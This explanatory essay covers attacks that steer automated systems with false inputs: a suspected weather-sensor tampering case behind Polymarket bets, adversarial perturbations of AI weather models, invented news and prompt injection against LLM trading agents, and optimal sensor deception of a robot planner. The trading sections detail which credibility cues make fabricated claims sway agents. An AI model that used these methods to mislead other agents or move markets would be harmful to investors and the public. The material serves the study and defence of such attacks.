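Locating the source of an AIS radio signal can take minutes if suitable receivers are within range, and hours if a satellite has to pass over first. The same technique can locate a transmitter of false GPS signals. AIS data can't, because they contain only the position that the ship's receiver computed. But the technique finds nothing when a ship is silent, and a small boat transmitting a tanker's identity can mislead it. It also can't locate the source of a message that was never sent by radio. Many tracking websites collect AIS data from volunteers' receivers over the internet, and a volunteer could make some up.

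## Tampered weather readings, from a betting market to AI forecasts

Analysts can check a ship's reported position against other evidence, but some systems rely on a single instrument. In April 2026, about $1.4 million in bets on the temperature in Paris depended on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, and somebody seems to have tampered with it.

### Two warm evenings at Charles de Gaulle

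Météo-France, the national weather service, runs the station. On the evenings of April 6 and 15, its temperature readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set that day's highest reading. On April 15, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, as it normally does toward night. The reading then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, and the humidity dropped abruptly.

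Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, offered contracts on each day's highest temperature in Paris. The contracts for these two days each attracted more than double the usual betting. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an anonymous user made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet on April 15. This payoff of about 180 to 1 implies a market price equivalent to a chance of only about 0.55%. According to the analytics firm Bubblemaps, the bet was 20 times larger than the user's typical one. The user later deleted the account. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that a user won $14,000 on the April 6 spike.

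A daily maximum is easy to inflate because one false high reading can set it, and later correct readings can't lower it. By contrast, a passing car could clear Weckert's fake traffic jam in Berlin. By evening the real high has usually passed, so few people expect the maximum to change, and a bet on a higher one pays well.

Reports disagree about what the user bet on April 15. According to Insurance Journal, the user bet that the day's high would not be 18°C, so any higher maximum would win. Kennedy and colleagues describe a bet on a high of exactly 22°C, which would lose if the station got too warm. Heating the sensor to win either bet would count as steering, but hitting exactly 22°C would have required much better control of the heat.

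### What is known about the tampering

The station's own data confirm the spikes, but the claim that someone caused them is a strong yet unproven allegation. Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based on an analysis of the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments", which it has not specified.

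The reported drop in humidity suggests that the air around the instruments really did get warmer. Warm air can hold more water vapor, so relative humidity falls when air heats up without gaining moisture. A relative humidity of 60% would drop to about 44% if the air warmed from 16.9°C to 21.9°C. Somebody who only altered the temperature figure in a computer would have left the humidity unchanged.

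The hairdryer in many accounts of the case is a rumor. Online forum users suggested a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes the idea to the weather service, but the service's statements to DL News and CNN don't mention a hairdryer.

There is also no public proof that the winning bettors tampered with anything. The size of the bet and the deleted account look suspicious, and DL News reports that a handful of new accounts won on the two days. But NPR doesn't say exactly when the $119 bet was placed. A user who happened to be watching the station's data could have bet during the first minutes of the spike, before other bettors noticed.

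The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. ANJ adds that Polymarket had no system for verifying the identity of its French and European users. This probably made the investigators' work harder. The authorities do not seem to have announced any arrests or charges.

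ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on July 16 on the legal ground that the site promoted illegal gambling. It cited the weather bets as an example of apparently rigged bets. Polymarket said in August that it had challenged the block in court, as 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports.

### Why exposing the spike didn't stop the payout

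Le Bourget airport is about 9 km from the Charles de Gaulle station and has a very similar climate. The average April high is 15.8°C at Charles de Gaulle and 16.1°C at Le Bourget, according to each station's *Fiche climatologique* on data.gouv.fr. Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike. If Le Bourget was also at about 17°C that evening and stayed there, the difference between the two airports grew from roughly zero to 5°C in 12 minutes.

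A program could flag such a difference almost immediately and delay a payment until someone had inspected the station, though it couldn't tell tampering from a broken sensor or a freak local gust of warm air. Even without such a program, people noticed quickly. Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged both spikes, and the meteorologist Ruben Hallali was among those who alerted Météo-France. Hallali's company certifies parametric insurance at the airport, which pays out when a measurement crosses a set level, without proof of loss, so false readings could trigger those payments too.

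None of them had any say over the bets. According to a copy on Polymarket Explorer, the April 3 contract was based on the day's highest temperature at Charles de Gaulle, in whole degrees, as shown on the weather website Wunderground. Once that day's data were final, no later revision counted, even a correction by Météo-France. The contracts for April 6 and 15 presumably had the same rules.

Polymarket kept using the Charles de Gaulle station after the first spike, including in the contract for April 16, also on Polymarket Explorer. Polymarket switched to Le Bourget on April 19, four days after the second spike.

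The new contracts also depend on one station. Under the rules for June 11, as copied on Polymarket Explorer, revisions count only until the first reading for the following day appears. Travel Extra puts one of the April spikes at 9:30 p.m. After a spike that late, Météo-France would have to notice and correct it, and the correction would have to reach Wunderground, all within about two and a half hours. Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7* shows that the same arrangement was still in place in August.

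Using the median of three stations would be safer. If they recorded highs of 18, 19 and 22°C, the median would be 19, and an attacker would have to heat a second station to raise it further. Polymarket could also hold payments for a few days, as long as it accepted corrections in the meantime. Bettors would have to wait for their money, but the delay would matter little for a weather bet.

### How a forecast handles a bad thermometer

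Weather forecasters have always had to deal with faulty instruments, so they don't rely on one station. They divide the atmosphere into a grid and estimate the conditions at every grid point from many sources, including ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. This process, called data assimilation, also uses a short-range forecast made from earlier data, known as the background, because yesterday's observations still help a lot in estimating today's weather.

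In its simplest form, data assimilation chooses the temperature *x* that minimizes

(*x* − *b*)²/σ_b² + the sum of (*x* − *y*ᵢ)²/σᵢ²

where *b* is the background temperature, each *y*ᵢ is an observation, and the σs are their typical errors. A source with a large typical error therefore has little influence. Suppose the background and nine thermometers all give 17°C, a tenth thermometer gives 22°C, and all have the same typical error. The estimate is their average, about 17.5°C. The false reading has moved it by less than half a degree.

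A forecasting center would probably have discarded the 22°C reading. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes the usual quality checks, which test whether an observation is consistent with its neighbors, with earlier readings and with the best available estimate. The Paris spike would likely have failed all three. An attacker who wants to change a forecast has to coordinate many errors, each small enough to pass these checks.

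### Small errors that add up

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast, an AI weather forecasting model from Google. GenCast takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the next one, 12 hours later. It starts with random noise and removes it in 40 steps until a plausible weather map remains. To forecast further ahead, it repeatedly feeds its latest prediction back in. Different starting noise gives a slightly different forecast, so GenCast makes several and uses their spread to measure uncertainty.

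The attacker looks for small changes to the two input states that make a later forecast match a chosen goal. Written as an optimization problem, this is:

minimize *A*(*f*(*X*₁ + δ₁, *X*₂ + δ₂))

Here *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the true input states, δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes, and *f* is the forecast. *A* is a score that gets lower as the forecast approaches the attacker's goal. To make the model forecast a false storm over London, for example, *A* can be the negative of the lowest wind speed forecast around London, so minimizing *A* raises the forecast wind speeds throughout the area.

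For each type of measurement, such as temperature, the changes must average zero over the whole grid, and their standard deviation must stay below a small maximum, ε. These limits are meant to hide the changes among the normal errors in weather data.

The search works much like training a neural network. A program calculates how a slight increase in each input would affect *A*, then nudges every input in the direction that helps. It shrinks the changes if they exceed the limit, and repeats this 50 times. Tracing the effect back through all 40 of GenCast's noise-removal steps would take too much computing, so the researchers used a shortened version with two steps, with new noise levels drawn each time.

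Such tiny changes can have a large effect because their effects add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a forecast depends equally on a million inputs. If each input has a random error, most of the errors cancel, and their combined effect is typically about 1,000 times that of a single error (the square root of a million). If an attacker chooses the direction of every error, none cancel, and the combined effect is a million times as large as that of one error. Real forecasts are more complicated, but the same principle explains how a model that copes well with ordinary noise can do badly when an attacker designs the noise.

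### Invented storms and a diverted hurricane

In the first test, Imgrund and colleagues tried to invent extreme weather. They picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and a random date in 2022 for each, then altered the input data from two days before that date. The table shows the results, with "added noise" measured relative to the usual error in the background forecast.

| | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
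|---|---|---|---|
| Average added noise needed to fake an extreme event | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Average change in the forecast with 0.25% added noise | +111 km/h | +24.6°C | +221 mm in 12 hours |
| Chance of detecting an attack just strong enough to fake an extreme event | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. This percentage describes how much noise the attack adds, not the share of values it changes. The experiments spread the changes over the whole grid, which holds over five million values.

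The paper is not entirely clear about how large the individual changes are. If the total noise rises by 0.08%, the added noise is about 4% of the usual error, because independent errors add as squares (√(1.0008² − 1) ≈ 0.04). With a usual error of 1°C, the changes would typically be about 0.04°C. If 0.08% is instead the size of the added noise itself, they would typically be about 0.0008°C. No forecaster would notice changes of either size by looking at the data.

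The second test used up to 0.25% added noise to hide or move real events in the forecast. The researchers altered data from two and a half days before Cyclone Amphan peaked in 2020. GenCast then forecast that the storm would drop its rain over the ocean and weaken before reaching land. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they altered the data to lower the forecast wind at the real landfall site near New Orleans and raise it at another place. The forecast storm moved there. Its center, located by its low air pressure, moved too, although they had targeted only the wind.

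The Katrina result is a clear case of steering, but it covers only one storm and used about three times as much noise as the average invented windstorm.

The altered forecast was less convincing in a third case, the European heat wave of 2006. It gave 5 to 10°C around the North Sea during record-breaking heat, which any forecaster would question. An invented rise of 24.6°C would attract the same suspicion. The researchers suggest that an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a specific, believable temperature.

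### How hard the changes are to detect

The detection test compares the total noise in the data with the normal amount. The researchers assumed that the defender knew the normal amount exactly and that it never varied, conditions far more favorable than any real forecasting center could have. The test still caught only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature. Two older attack methods needed much more noise to achieve the same effect, and the test caught them over 95% of the time in all but one case.

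The low detection rates apply to attacks that barely reached the threshold for extreme weather. The stronger changes used for Katrina should be easier to detect, but the paper gives no detection rate for them. The paper concludes that statistical detection is not a viable defense, but it reports only one test, which measures the amount of noise but not its pattern. Changes designed to push a forecast in one direction may have a recognizable pattern, although an attacker who knew about a test for that pattern could try to evade it.

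### From the grid back to the instruments

The attack assumes the attacker has a complete copy of the forecasting model. That is realistic for now, because the developers of many leading weather models publish them. Without a copy, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error. GenCast's forecasts advance in steps of 12 hours, so 1,000 attempts on the live system would take about 500 days.

The bigger weakness is that the researchers changed the finished grid, while a real attacker could only change the observations that go into it. They argue that one dishonest satellite operator would still have enough influence. About 100 weather satellites contribute data, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error, well above the 0.25% limit. Polar-orbiting satellites also cover the whole Earth about every 12 hours.

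But an attacker with enough influence might still be unable to produce the right pattern. A satellite measures radiation, and data assimilation combines its measurements with other observations to estimate temperature, wind and humidity at many heights. The attacker would have to find false radiation readings that data assimilation would turn into the intended changes on the grid. The paper doesn't try to find such readings.

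Timing is also a problem for the attacker, because the search for harmful changes starts from the finished grid, and by then it is too late to alter the observations behind it. The attacker would have to predict the grid, and the errors in that prediction would probably be much larger than the changes. Imgrund and colleagues made their changes robust to GenCast's random starting noise, but they didn't test whether the changes still work when the attacker's estimate of the weather is slightly wrong.

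The attacker would also have to keep tampering with the readings, because forecasting centers make new forecasts as observations arrive, and untampered data would soon show that Katrina was still heading for New Orleans. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that a longer attack could spread its changes over several days and make each one even smaller.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, present a second attack of this kind, WAAPO, on the AI weather model FourCastNet. They also assume full knowledge of the model and change its starting grid. They note that earlier tests with random noise had little effect on FourCastNet's average forecast, but their designed changes had a large effect. In one test with no limits on the changes, they made a 24-hour forecast of global temperatures closer to the weather expected at 120 hours than to the true weather at 24 hours.

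WAAPO then adds restrictions to make the changes less conspicuous. The attacker can limit them to certain variables, such as temperature, and to one region, such as South America. Regional changes are closer to what someone could do by tampering with local instruments. The optimization also penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring points and values outside a realistic range. But a realistic value can still be badly wrong. A range check alone would have accepted the airport spike, because 17°C and 22°C are both believable April temperatures in Paris. WAAPO's range limit is therefore looser than the limit used by Imgrund and colleagues, who kept the changes within the normal errors of the data.

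A person with a hairdryer couldn't carry out either attack. The attacks show that AI weather models can be extremely sensitive to deliberately designed errors, but not that anyone could get those errors into a real forecast. Imgrund and colleagues didn't run their attack on a traditional model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, so their results can't show how much of the problem is specific to AI.

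### Checking one forecast against another

Imgrund and colleagues recommended delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models until forecasters could fully trust the underlying data, but forecasting centers have gone ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, and the US agency NOAA introduced its own AI models in December 2025.

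Forecasters can check an AI forecast against one from a traditional model. The traditional model may use the same altered data, but changes designed to exploit GenCast would probably affect it much less. A center that ran the traditional model only when the AI predicted extreme weather could expose an invented storm but would miss a hidden one, because a calm forecast would not trigger the check. To catch both, it would have to compare the two models all the time.

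Even then, a forecaster couldn't tell from the disagreement which model was right. AI models have sometimes predicted extreme weather earlier and more accurately than traditional ones, so a forecaster who always sided with the traditional model would lose some of the AI's benefit.

A center could also use only satellites it trusts. By the researchers' count, the United States operates 49 of the weather satellites that contribute data, Europe 14 and China 3. Excluding another country's satellites would keep out false data from its operators, but it would also remove genuine observations and could make the forecast less accurate even on days without an attack.

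## Invented news posts and automated trading

Some trading programs read news as well as prices, so a false report can make them sell shares in a company where nothing has happened. On April 23, 2013, one false tweet briefly cut the value of the US stock market by more than $130 billion.

### The false Associated Press tweet

Hackers broke into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency with millions of followers. At 1:07 p.m. in New York, they posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets.

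The Dow, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1%, from 14,699 to 14,555. The broader S&P 500 fell 0.93%, a paper loss that Reuters calculated at $136.5 billion, International Business Times reports. Prices recovered within minutes. The S&P 500 closed 1.04% higher, according to International Business Times UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*.

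Accounts differ on whether trading programs started the fall. Scientific American, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that programs scanning news feeds treated the tweet as real news and triggered sell orders. But according to Fortune (2013), Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought that people made the first trades and that programs, which follow the market, then joined in. He said that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted about 15 seconds after the tweet, while most trading programs respond within milliseconds. This timing makes his account more convincing, but the University at Buffalo (2015), describing a later study of the crash, says that nobody knows for sure what caused it.

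The services that scanned news for traders already considered a source's reputation, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*. This would have made the tweet more convincing, since it came from the AP's real account. But before the AP announced the hack, one service, Dataminr, warned its clients that the report might be wrong.

None of these accounts suggests that the hackers traded on the fall, so this looks like disruption and not steering.

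### An attacker who can only post

The 2013 hackers needed a trusted account. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested a weaker attacker who has only an ordinary social media account. This attacker doesn't know which model the trading agent uses, can't change its instructions, and has no money to trade with.

The agent is a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each decision, it receives a stock's price, standard indicators of the price trend, its current holding, its cash and a block of news text. It outputs buy, sell or hold, and a number of shares. Its instructions are to follow the trend.

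Wang and Saxena wrote 62 short templates for false items. Twenty-five vary the technique, using for example a hard factual claim, a vague report about investors' mood or a fake panel of indicators. The other 37 vary the event, such as a takeover or a regulator's decision. The study covers 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions, all on historical data with no real orders.

In the main test, invented news changed 62% of decisions, while prompt injection, which tries to give the agent new instructions, changed 14%. The comparison is slightly unfair because a quarter of the injection attempts tried to misuse tools, and this agent has no tools. Without those attempts, the rate for prompt injection is 16%. The gap is still large, which makes sense because the agent is meant to react to news.

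Hard factual claims were the most effective technique, at 79%, and reports about mood the least, at 51%. Two claims of about 30 words each changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. In a smaller test on three stocks, adding up to 240 headlines about the general economy to the feed made no difference, though genuine reporting that contradicted the claim might have worked better. News that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

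### Credibility cues

Small changes in wording can determine whether the agent accepts a claim. Wang and Saxena tested a false report of a chief executive's arrest. When they removed either the named source or the urgent wording, the report's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Describing the report as unconfirmed cut its success rate by 60% to 80%.

This evidence is fairly thin. Each report in this test ran on only one stock, five times per version. Even if the repetitions were independent, five failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). One of the phrases the researchers count as a source also mentioned a trading halt, which is important news in its own right.

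Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that the publisher's label made no difference to programs that read news and estimate the probability of an event. Five invented articles per question raised the estimates by about 21 percentage points on average, whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. Balanced articles on the same topics raised them by only about 4 points. This may not conflict with Wang and Saxena's result, because Lu and Zhang changed only the label, while Wang and Saxena changed the text itself. The forecasting programs also summarize each article before estimating, and the summary may leave out the publisher.

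### What the agent was already going to do

The fake indicator panels changed 91% of decisions on the ten stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% on the five it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that a fake panel can create a trade where the agent planned none, but can't contradict a purchase that its real indicators support.

The 12% has a simpler explanation. The paper describes these panels as bullish, meaning they suggest the price will rise. An agent that was about to buy will still buy after reading one, and the study counts this as a failed attack because its decision didn't change. The 12% therefore doesn't show that the agent resisted the false panel.

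The same problem affects stocks that the agent already owned. It was going to sell them anyway, so bad news couldn't change its decision, and the success rate was 0%. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the 0% rate doesn't show robustness. Hard factual claims worked 69% of the time when the agent would have held and 100% of the time when it was about to buy.

### How much of this is steering

An attack in this study succeeds if it changes the agent's action or the number of shares in any way, even if the new decision isn't the one the attacker wanted. Random variation doesn't explain the successes, because the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs without an attack.

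For the event templates, Wang and Saxena report that the agent's decision changed in 543 of 990 runs. In 474 of those, the agent took the intended action, which is 87% of the changes but only 48% of all runs. In another 60 runs, bad news stopped the agent from buying without making it sell, which would also suit an attacker who wants the price to fall. Only nine changes went the wrong way. Reports about insiders or company management were the most effective, with 97% of changes in the intended direction. For reports about mood, the share was 52%, close to chance.

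There is no such breakdown for the 62% figure, which comes from the technique templates. The best estimate of steering from this study is therefore about half of all attempts. Two other studies found lower rates:

| Study | False news | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, techniques | One invented item | Any change | 62% |
| Wang and Saxena, events | One invented item | Any change | 55% |
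| Wang and Saxena, events | One invented item | Change to the intended action | 48% |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader* | Subtly altered Bitcoin news | Any change | 27% |
| Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* | A tenth of news articles replaced | Change to the intended action | 19–22% |

The last row is the strictest test of steering. Na and colleagues count only days when the agent would not already have done what the attacker wanted, and measure how often it switched to the attacker's choice. For purchases, replacing 80% of the articles instead of 10% raised this rate from 19% to only 31%. Liu and colleagues' attacker could also alter the agent's instructions, so it had more power than a person who can only post. The agents and the news differ too much for a direct comparison, but 62% looks high for this kind of attack.

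Steering an agent's trades also doesn't guarantee that its owner loses money, because the result depends on how the market moves. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of repeated false reports on six stocks, using accounts that each held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Compared with no attack, false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, while false bad news left them $309 worse off.

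### Larger models

Wang and Saxena also tried five of the strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, with five stocks and three repetitions.

| Technique | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual claim | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Report about mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake panel of indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several invented sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| All five attacks | 65% | 44% | 45% |

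GPT-4o could check a fake panel against the real indicators, but it had no similar data for checking a claim that an executive had been arrested. GPT-5 ignored the arrest report for the two stocks it didn't own but often acted on it for the three it owned. GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study came out in October 2026, so these results don't show how well the best current models would do.

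In most of these tests, the false item was labeled as adversarial, which may have made the models look safer than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, never changed its decision when the item was labeled. When the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed, they changed 46% of its decisions. The rate for three other small models was 60% to 72%. Wang and Saxena changed the position of the item along with the label, so either could explain the difference.

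### Teams of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three arrangements with a single agent, using 200 attacks on each:

| Arrangement | How it works | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and decides | 75% |
| Debate | Three analysts discuss for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
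| Star | Three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |

In the debate, the analysts tended to agree on the false story, and the trader then treated their agreement as evidence. In the chain and the star, the trader received a more cautious summary and usually did nothing. The false story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run.

The star may have a low rate only because it is slow to act on any dramatic news. It made the same decisions as the single agent on eight ordinary news feeds, but only one of those decisions was a trade. The researchers didn't test it on true reports of sudden events.

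Na and colleagues found that no arrangement was safe in general. When three analysts decided by majority vote, poisoned news worked only 0.7% of the time if the attacker wanted the system to sell, but 44% of the time if the attacker wanted it to buy. A majority vote protects against one bad analyst only if the honest analysts agree. On about 45% of the days when the attack could have made a difference, at least one honest analyst already favored buying, so the attacker needed only one more vote.

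### A fixed procedure against a flexible agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared an adaptive agent, which chooses its own tools and steps, with a procedural one, which always follows the same stages of analysis, decision and trading. Each had $5,000 to invest in about 100 large US-listed stocks. The test replayed one month of October prices without trading fees. In the attacks, invented reports of crises and breakthroughs replaced the real news about some companies.

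| Agent | News | Return | Most ever held in one stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | None added | 7.8% | 39% |
| Adaptive | Real | 11.6% | 80% |
| Adaptive | False | 5.3% | 77% |
| Procedural | No attack | 0.9% | 19% |
| Procedural | False | 5.8% | 19% |

False news cut the adaptive agent's return by more than half compared with real news. The paper describes the procedural agent's 5.8% return as close to normal, but its own figures for that agent without an attack are 0.9% to 1.0%. The returns therefore don't show that the procedural agent was unaffected. The size of its holdings is better evidence, because it never put more than 19% of its money into one stock, with or without false news.

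The procedural agent seems to have resisted the false stories better because its design spread its money around, not because it recognized them as false. The adaptive agent made equally large bets on real news. With only one month of data, luck could also explain much of the difference in returns.

The fixed procedure didn't help when Yan and colleagues falsified the agent's record of what it owned. The agent kept selling shares that the record still listed but it no longer had, and it lost 61% of its money. Someone who can only post news couldn't falsify the record, because that requires access to the system itself.

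### Many agents and one post

A single misled agent with a small account barely affects a stock's price. The danger is greater if hundreds of agents read the same post and react alike. In their earlier study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated this.

They first showed three recent models an unsourced headline saying that a company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

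The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as the real models had. Other traders bought whenever the price was too low. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. In one typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, much as the real market did in 2013.

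Two hundred agents hold 60,000 shares between them. The same simulated market fell only 2.6% during a sale of twice that many shares, spread over ten minutes. The agents caused more damage with fewer shares because their orders arrived within about four minutes. An attacker who had bet against the stock before posting the headline would profit, which makes this a case of steering even though the attacker did not tamper with an agent or a stock exchange.

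The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on how deep the market is and how closely the agents' timing matches. The simulated stock was thinly traded, and in a market five times as deep the researchers needed 1,500 agents. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to trade the same stock in the same way. When the agents made decisions at different intervals, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 caused one in 97%.

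US stock exchanges pause trading after sharp moves, but this safeguard never activated in 300 simulated attacks with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with its average over the past five minutes, and the average fell along with the price.

### Why the text can't settle the question

Wang and Saxena also gave the three models the 2013 tweet with "the President" in place of Obama's name. DeepSeek sold 99% of the time and Gemini 96%. With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold 28% of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently recalled the event instead of assessing the claim, and such recall wouldn't help against a new hoax.

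Luna responded more cautiously to the tweet, nearly always holding its shares and replying that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time when given a fake press release modeled on one from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

A filter that checks only the text cannot distinguish the first true report of an executive's arrest from a false one if both use the same words. If it blocks 80% of false reports of this kind, it will also block about 80% of true ones written the same way. Removing credibility cues has the same drawback, because real breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent.

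This argument applies to well-written fakes, and some fakes are easier to detect. Lu and Zhang's filter for unusually predictable text removed all of their machine-written articles, along with 5% of real news. But when they generated the articles slightly differently, the filter caught only 31% of them.

### What checking would cost a trader

Checking provenance could help if companies digitally signed their announcements, or if traders acted only on official filings. But traders would then miss true scoops, since a journalist who discovers wrongdoing usually has no signed statement from the company. Checking the name of the source is not enough, because the AP tweet came from a real AP account and the Emulex release came through a real news wire.

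Few trading agents keep the information that such checks require. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that both records where news came from and looks for a second source. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found only one system that logs the steps from evidence to trade. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell which report caused a bad decision.

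Corroboration takes time and works only if the second source is independent. The 4,000 retweets of the false AP report added no evidence that it was true. In Lu and Zhang's tests, making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median nearly eliminated the effect of one false article. Five false articles still flipped 52% of the forecasts that could be flipped, because they often outnumbered the real ones.

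Waiting is the simplest check. A trader who waited ten minutes in 2013 would have learned that the tweet was false. But if the report had been true, most of the price change might have happened by then. Suppose acting at once on a true report earns 4% more than waiting, and acting on a false one loses 4%. Waiting is then better only if more than half of such reports are false, so a fast trader may reasonably accept losses from an occasional hoax.

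This reasoning works less well when many agents sell together. Wang and Saxena simulated true news that lowered a stock's value by 8%. With 400 agents, their selling pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares.

A broker can also limit the damage by freezing the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, which doesn't require judging the news. In the simulation, this reduced the average fall after the false headline from 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused unnecessary freezes in calm markets, from 0.6 an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents to 2.4 with 400 Gemini agents. Automatically selling after a 3% loss was much worse than freezing orders. Each round of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

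## Calculating how to mislead a robot to a decoy goal

An attacker who knows exactly how a planner turns signals into actions can calculate the best false signals in advance, rather than finding them by trial and error as the people who faked traffic jams did. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025) work out this calculation in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* for a robot that navigates by sensors and beacons along its route.

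In the opening example, the robot is an intruder heading for a protected area, and the defenders swap the signals of some beacons so that it ends up at a guard tower. Someone could use the same method to send a delivery robot into danger. Both are cases of steering because whoever swaps the signals chooses the destination beforehand.

### The problem in symbols

The robot's world is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states *S*, a starting state *s*₀, a set of actions *A* and a set of observations Ω. *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* takes the robot from state *s* to state *s*′. *O*(*s*) is the observation the robot receives in state *s*. Several states can produce the same observation, so the robot can't always tell which state it is in.

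The robot follows a finite-state controller, which is a fixed rule with a small memory. The memory is in one of a few nodes *N*, starting at *n*₀. When the robot receives observation *o* in node *n*, γ(*n*, *o*) gives its action and δ(*n*, *o*) gives its next node.

An observation alteration α replaces each observation *o* with α(*o*). The attacker chooses it before the robot sets off and can't change it later. Replacing *o* with *o*′ has a cost *c*(*o*, *o*′), and the total cost can't exceed a budget *B*. The attacker wants the alteration within this budget that makes the robot most likely to reach a decoy, a chosen set of states *S*_D.

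To calculate that probability for a given alteration, follow the state *s* and the memory node *n* together through one time step:

1. The world produces *O*(*s*), but the robot receives α(*O*(*s*)).
2. The controller picks the action *a* = γ(*n*, α(*O*(*s*))).
3. The memory moves to *n*′ = δ(*n*, α(*O*(*s*))).
4. The world moves to *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′).

Nobody has any choices left to make, so the pair (*s*, *n*) forms a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. Let *T*(*q*, *q*′) be the probability of moving from pair *q* to pair *q*′, and *z*_q the probability of eventually reaching the decoy from *q*. Then *z*_q is 1 at the decoy and 0 wherever no path leads there. Everywhere else:

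*z*_q = the sum over all *q*′ of *T*(*q*, *q*′) × *z*_q′

Suppose each time a robot leaves a junction, it has an 80% chance of reaching the decoy, a 10% chance of reaching its real goal and a 10% chance of slipping back to the junction. Its overall chance of reaching the decoy, *z*, satisfies *z* = 0.8 + 0.1*z*, so *z* is about 0.89. A larger map has one equation for every pair, and the solution at (*s*₀, *n*₀) is the attack's chance of success.

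### Three corridors

Suppose a robot enters one of three corridors, with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Each corridor has a beacon, and an altered beacon sends the robot to the decoy. The beacons cost 5, 3 and 3 to alter, and the attacker has a budget of 6.

Altering the beacons for the two less likely corridors uses all 6 available units and gives a probability of 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. Altering the beacon for the most likely corridor uses 5 units and gives only 0.45, and the remaining unit is not enough to alter another beacon.

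| Altered beacons | Chance of reaching the decoy | Cost | Cost if the defender raises the second beacon's to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 0.35 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| Second and third | 0.55 | 6 | 7 |
| First and third | 0.65 | 8 | 8 |
| First and second | 0.80 | 8 | 9 |

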